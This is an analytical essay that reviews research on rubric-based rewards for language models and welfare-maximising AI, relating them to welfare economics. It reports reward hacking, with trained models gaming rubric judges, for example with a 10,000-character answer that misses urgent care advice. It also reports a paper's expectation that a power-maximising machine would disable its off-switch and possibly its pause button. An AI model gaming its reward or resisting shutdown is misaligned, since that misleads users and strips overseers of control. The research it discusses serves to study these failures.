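For questions without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used rubrics to train a small model to give medical advice. It kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they were combined into a reward, a change similar to the lottery proposed for districts.

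The paper reports two scores for each version, both out of 100. The rubric score uses the same kind of criteria as the training did. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
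| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that void a group | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten criteria, all in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

When the model was trained on the weighted sum, its rubric score rose but its appropriateness fell by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and did not meet either of the doctors' criteria for that case. Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers helped.

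The researchers could see the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A model could therefore earn a much higher reward by dropping the advice and mentioning an item. Ravallion calculated similar trade-offs for the Human Development Index, and designers could do the same for any measure before making it a target.

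Grouping criteria, so that a model is rewarded only when it meets all of them, changes how much each improvement adds to its score. Suppose the reward consists of three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them with independent probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. Raising its chance of meeting the third by ten percentage points adds 3.3 points to its expected score if the criteria are summed, but only 1 point if they are grouped. If it met each of the other two with probability 0.9, the same improvement would add 8.1 points to the grouped score. Under grouping, a model that is failing at the main task therefore gains little from meeting easy additional criteria.

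That is the logic of floors, and it seems to work here, since grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But one overall judgement recovered slightly more, and it is a single number, just as GDP is. The result seems to depend on whether a program can earn credit for each criterion separately. The all-or-nothing version also gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups. Districts far below a floor, or safely above it, would have much the same problem.

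None of the rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Training a model to copy example answers, without maximising any reward, raised it to 66.3, though that model got worse at a test of scientific reasoning. The change also varied by subject. Under a weighted sum, the equivalent score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

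### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal but attributed it to the content of the rubrics. They trained a model on medical questions with an accurate judge, then had three leading language models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when they were not.

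Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' total weight, and criteria for being correct or leaving something out made up only 8.6 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be bad.

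*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* replies that changing the aggregation alone changes the outcome, and attributes most of the remaining damage to adding the group scores together. Its own table makes the second claim doubtful. When all the criteria are in one group, there are no group scores to add, yet appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's. Aggregation seems to explain part of the damage, and omission probably explains much of the rest.

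Mahmoud and colleagues also studied what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Among the criteria that a model had newly met according to its judge, they measured the share that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak judge in medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Better checking therefore greatly reduced false gains, much as automatic monitors did in Chinese cities.

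In about a third of the 53,447 false credits, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. A reward with floors depends on several criteria holding together, so it relies on the kind of check that these judges often got wrong. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. That is a reason to doubt that their errors would be independent in an ensemble, though it doesn't prove that the two judges went wrong on the same answers.

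*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that ignored a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. With the full rubric, a model trained on science questions reached 67.5 on a stronger judge's score, then averaged 50.4 late in training. When the reward ignored about half the criteria, the late average was 57.4. In medicine, the same change raised the late average from 28.2 to 30.1. The model still declined after its peak, which is unsurprising because random omission adds noise that makes any one way of gaming the reward less reliable but doesn't change the average incentive. Varying a formula this way protects it less than keeping it secret.

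### Human power as one objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) cite Sen and Nussbaum in support of a duty to empower others, and design a machine that would maximise what people are able to do. Their measure counts all the goals a person could achieve, rather than using a list of capabilities, which they consider difficult to compile. It ignores which goals the person has now, so someone who has learnt to want little still counts as deprived, and lowering people's hopes does not improve the machine's score. In this respect the measure is closer to Sen's approach than life satisfaction is.

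For each possible goal, the machine estimates the probability V that the person could bring it about, given what she knows, how well she chooses and how others behave. It then calculates

X = Σ V²

and defines her power as the base-2 logarithm of X. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of four goals has an X of 4 and a power of 2. If each attempt succeeded only half the time, X would be 1 and her power would be zero. Squaring the probabilities makes the machine prefer reliable options.

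Within one life, this measure treats goals as interchangeable. If a woman loses the ability to see a doctor and gains the ability to reach some other goal, X does not change. The result also depends heavily on how the designers divide up the goals. If they count each of eight breakfast cereals as a separate goal, choosing among them gives a power of 3, while deciding freely both whether to work and whether to marry gives four combinations and a power of 2. Sen and Nussbaum would object that some opportunities matter more than others.

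The machine tries to keep the sum of 1/X across people low, which favours those with few options. In the paper's examples, if two people have 100 options each, the machine will take one option from the first only if the second gains at least two. If the second already has 200, that person must gain at least five.

Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Cutting someone from two options to one raises 1/X from 0.5 to 1, and no gain to one other person who already has two options can make up for that. But gains to several people can. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the machine leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other two eight each, the sum falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. By contrast, Nussbaum's thresholds protect a last choice no matter how many other people would gain.

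The machine is also designed not to always take the action with the best score, in case the measure misses some important aspect of power. With the setting used in the experiment, if it had only two actions to choose from and one scored twice as badly as the other, it would take the worse one about once in 33 times.

The experiment was small, with one simulated robot and one simulated human on a grid, and a locked door blocking the human's way. In all five training runs, the robot learnt to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the human wanted to go. With only one human, it never had to trade one person's power against another's. But from their analysis of other situations, Heitzig and Potham expect that such a machine would usually disable a button that destroyed it, and might also disable its pause button if it rated its own help highly enough. Maximising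 people's options can therefore conflict with letting them control the machine.

### Total welfare with limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare but set a floor for each person. They measure welfare relative to a system that chooses at random, so anyone below zero is worse off than under random choice. They prove that the best system under these floors also maximises a weighted total, in which people whose floors bind get extra weight. That extra weight is the shadow price of the person's floor, just as a floor on a good has a shadow price.

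Under this equivalence, the weight that matches a floor changes with other people's stakes. Suppose a system can toss a coin between two policies (t = 0), always choose the first (t = 1) or do anything in between. Alice and Bob each gain 3t and Carol loses 4t. The total is 2t, so a system that maximises it always chooses the first policy, and Carol loses 4. If a floor limits Carol's loss to 1, t can be no higher than 0.25. The matching weight for Carol is 1.5, but the weighted total is then zero for every t, so the weights alone do not determine t = 0.25. If Bob's gain rises to 5t, the floor still limits Carol's loss to 1, but a system with her weight fixed at 1.5 would return to t = 1 and she would lose 4.

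Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between language models' answers. Maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. Floors prevented that but lowered average welfare. This loss grew as the floors rose, and it came from a small number of people. These results are calculations from recorded preferences, and nobody trained or deployed a system. The calculations assume that a fixed list of features captures what people care about, so a floor does not protect against harms that the features miss.

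### From trained models to human welfare

A reward model misjudges answers because of gaps in its training, while a statistical office's figures also depend on local officials who may want to hide something. The programs in these experiments could not lobby for a different rubric, hire the judge or decide who collected the data. But they searched for weaknesses more persistently than most officials would, and they lacked the professional pride that can restrain officials. The results are therefore better evidence about the incentives a formula creates than about how far people will act on them.

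The true objective is also known with less certainty than in the simulated grids. In the rubric experiments, other language models gave the final verdict, and they may share the faults of the judge used in training. Many of the papers also test remedies that their own authors propose.

None of these trained systems was assessed by its effect on what people can do or be. The medical rubrics record whether an answer tells a parent to seek emergency care, whereas Sen would ask whether the parent can reach a hospital. Heitzig and Potham's robot did increase what a person could do, but the person was simulated and the goals were squares on a grid. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want machines to use richer models of what people value, but describe such models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.
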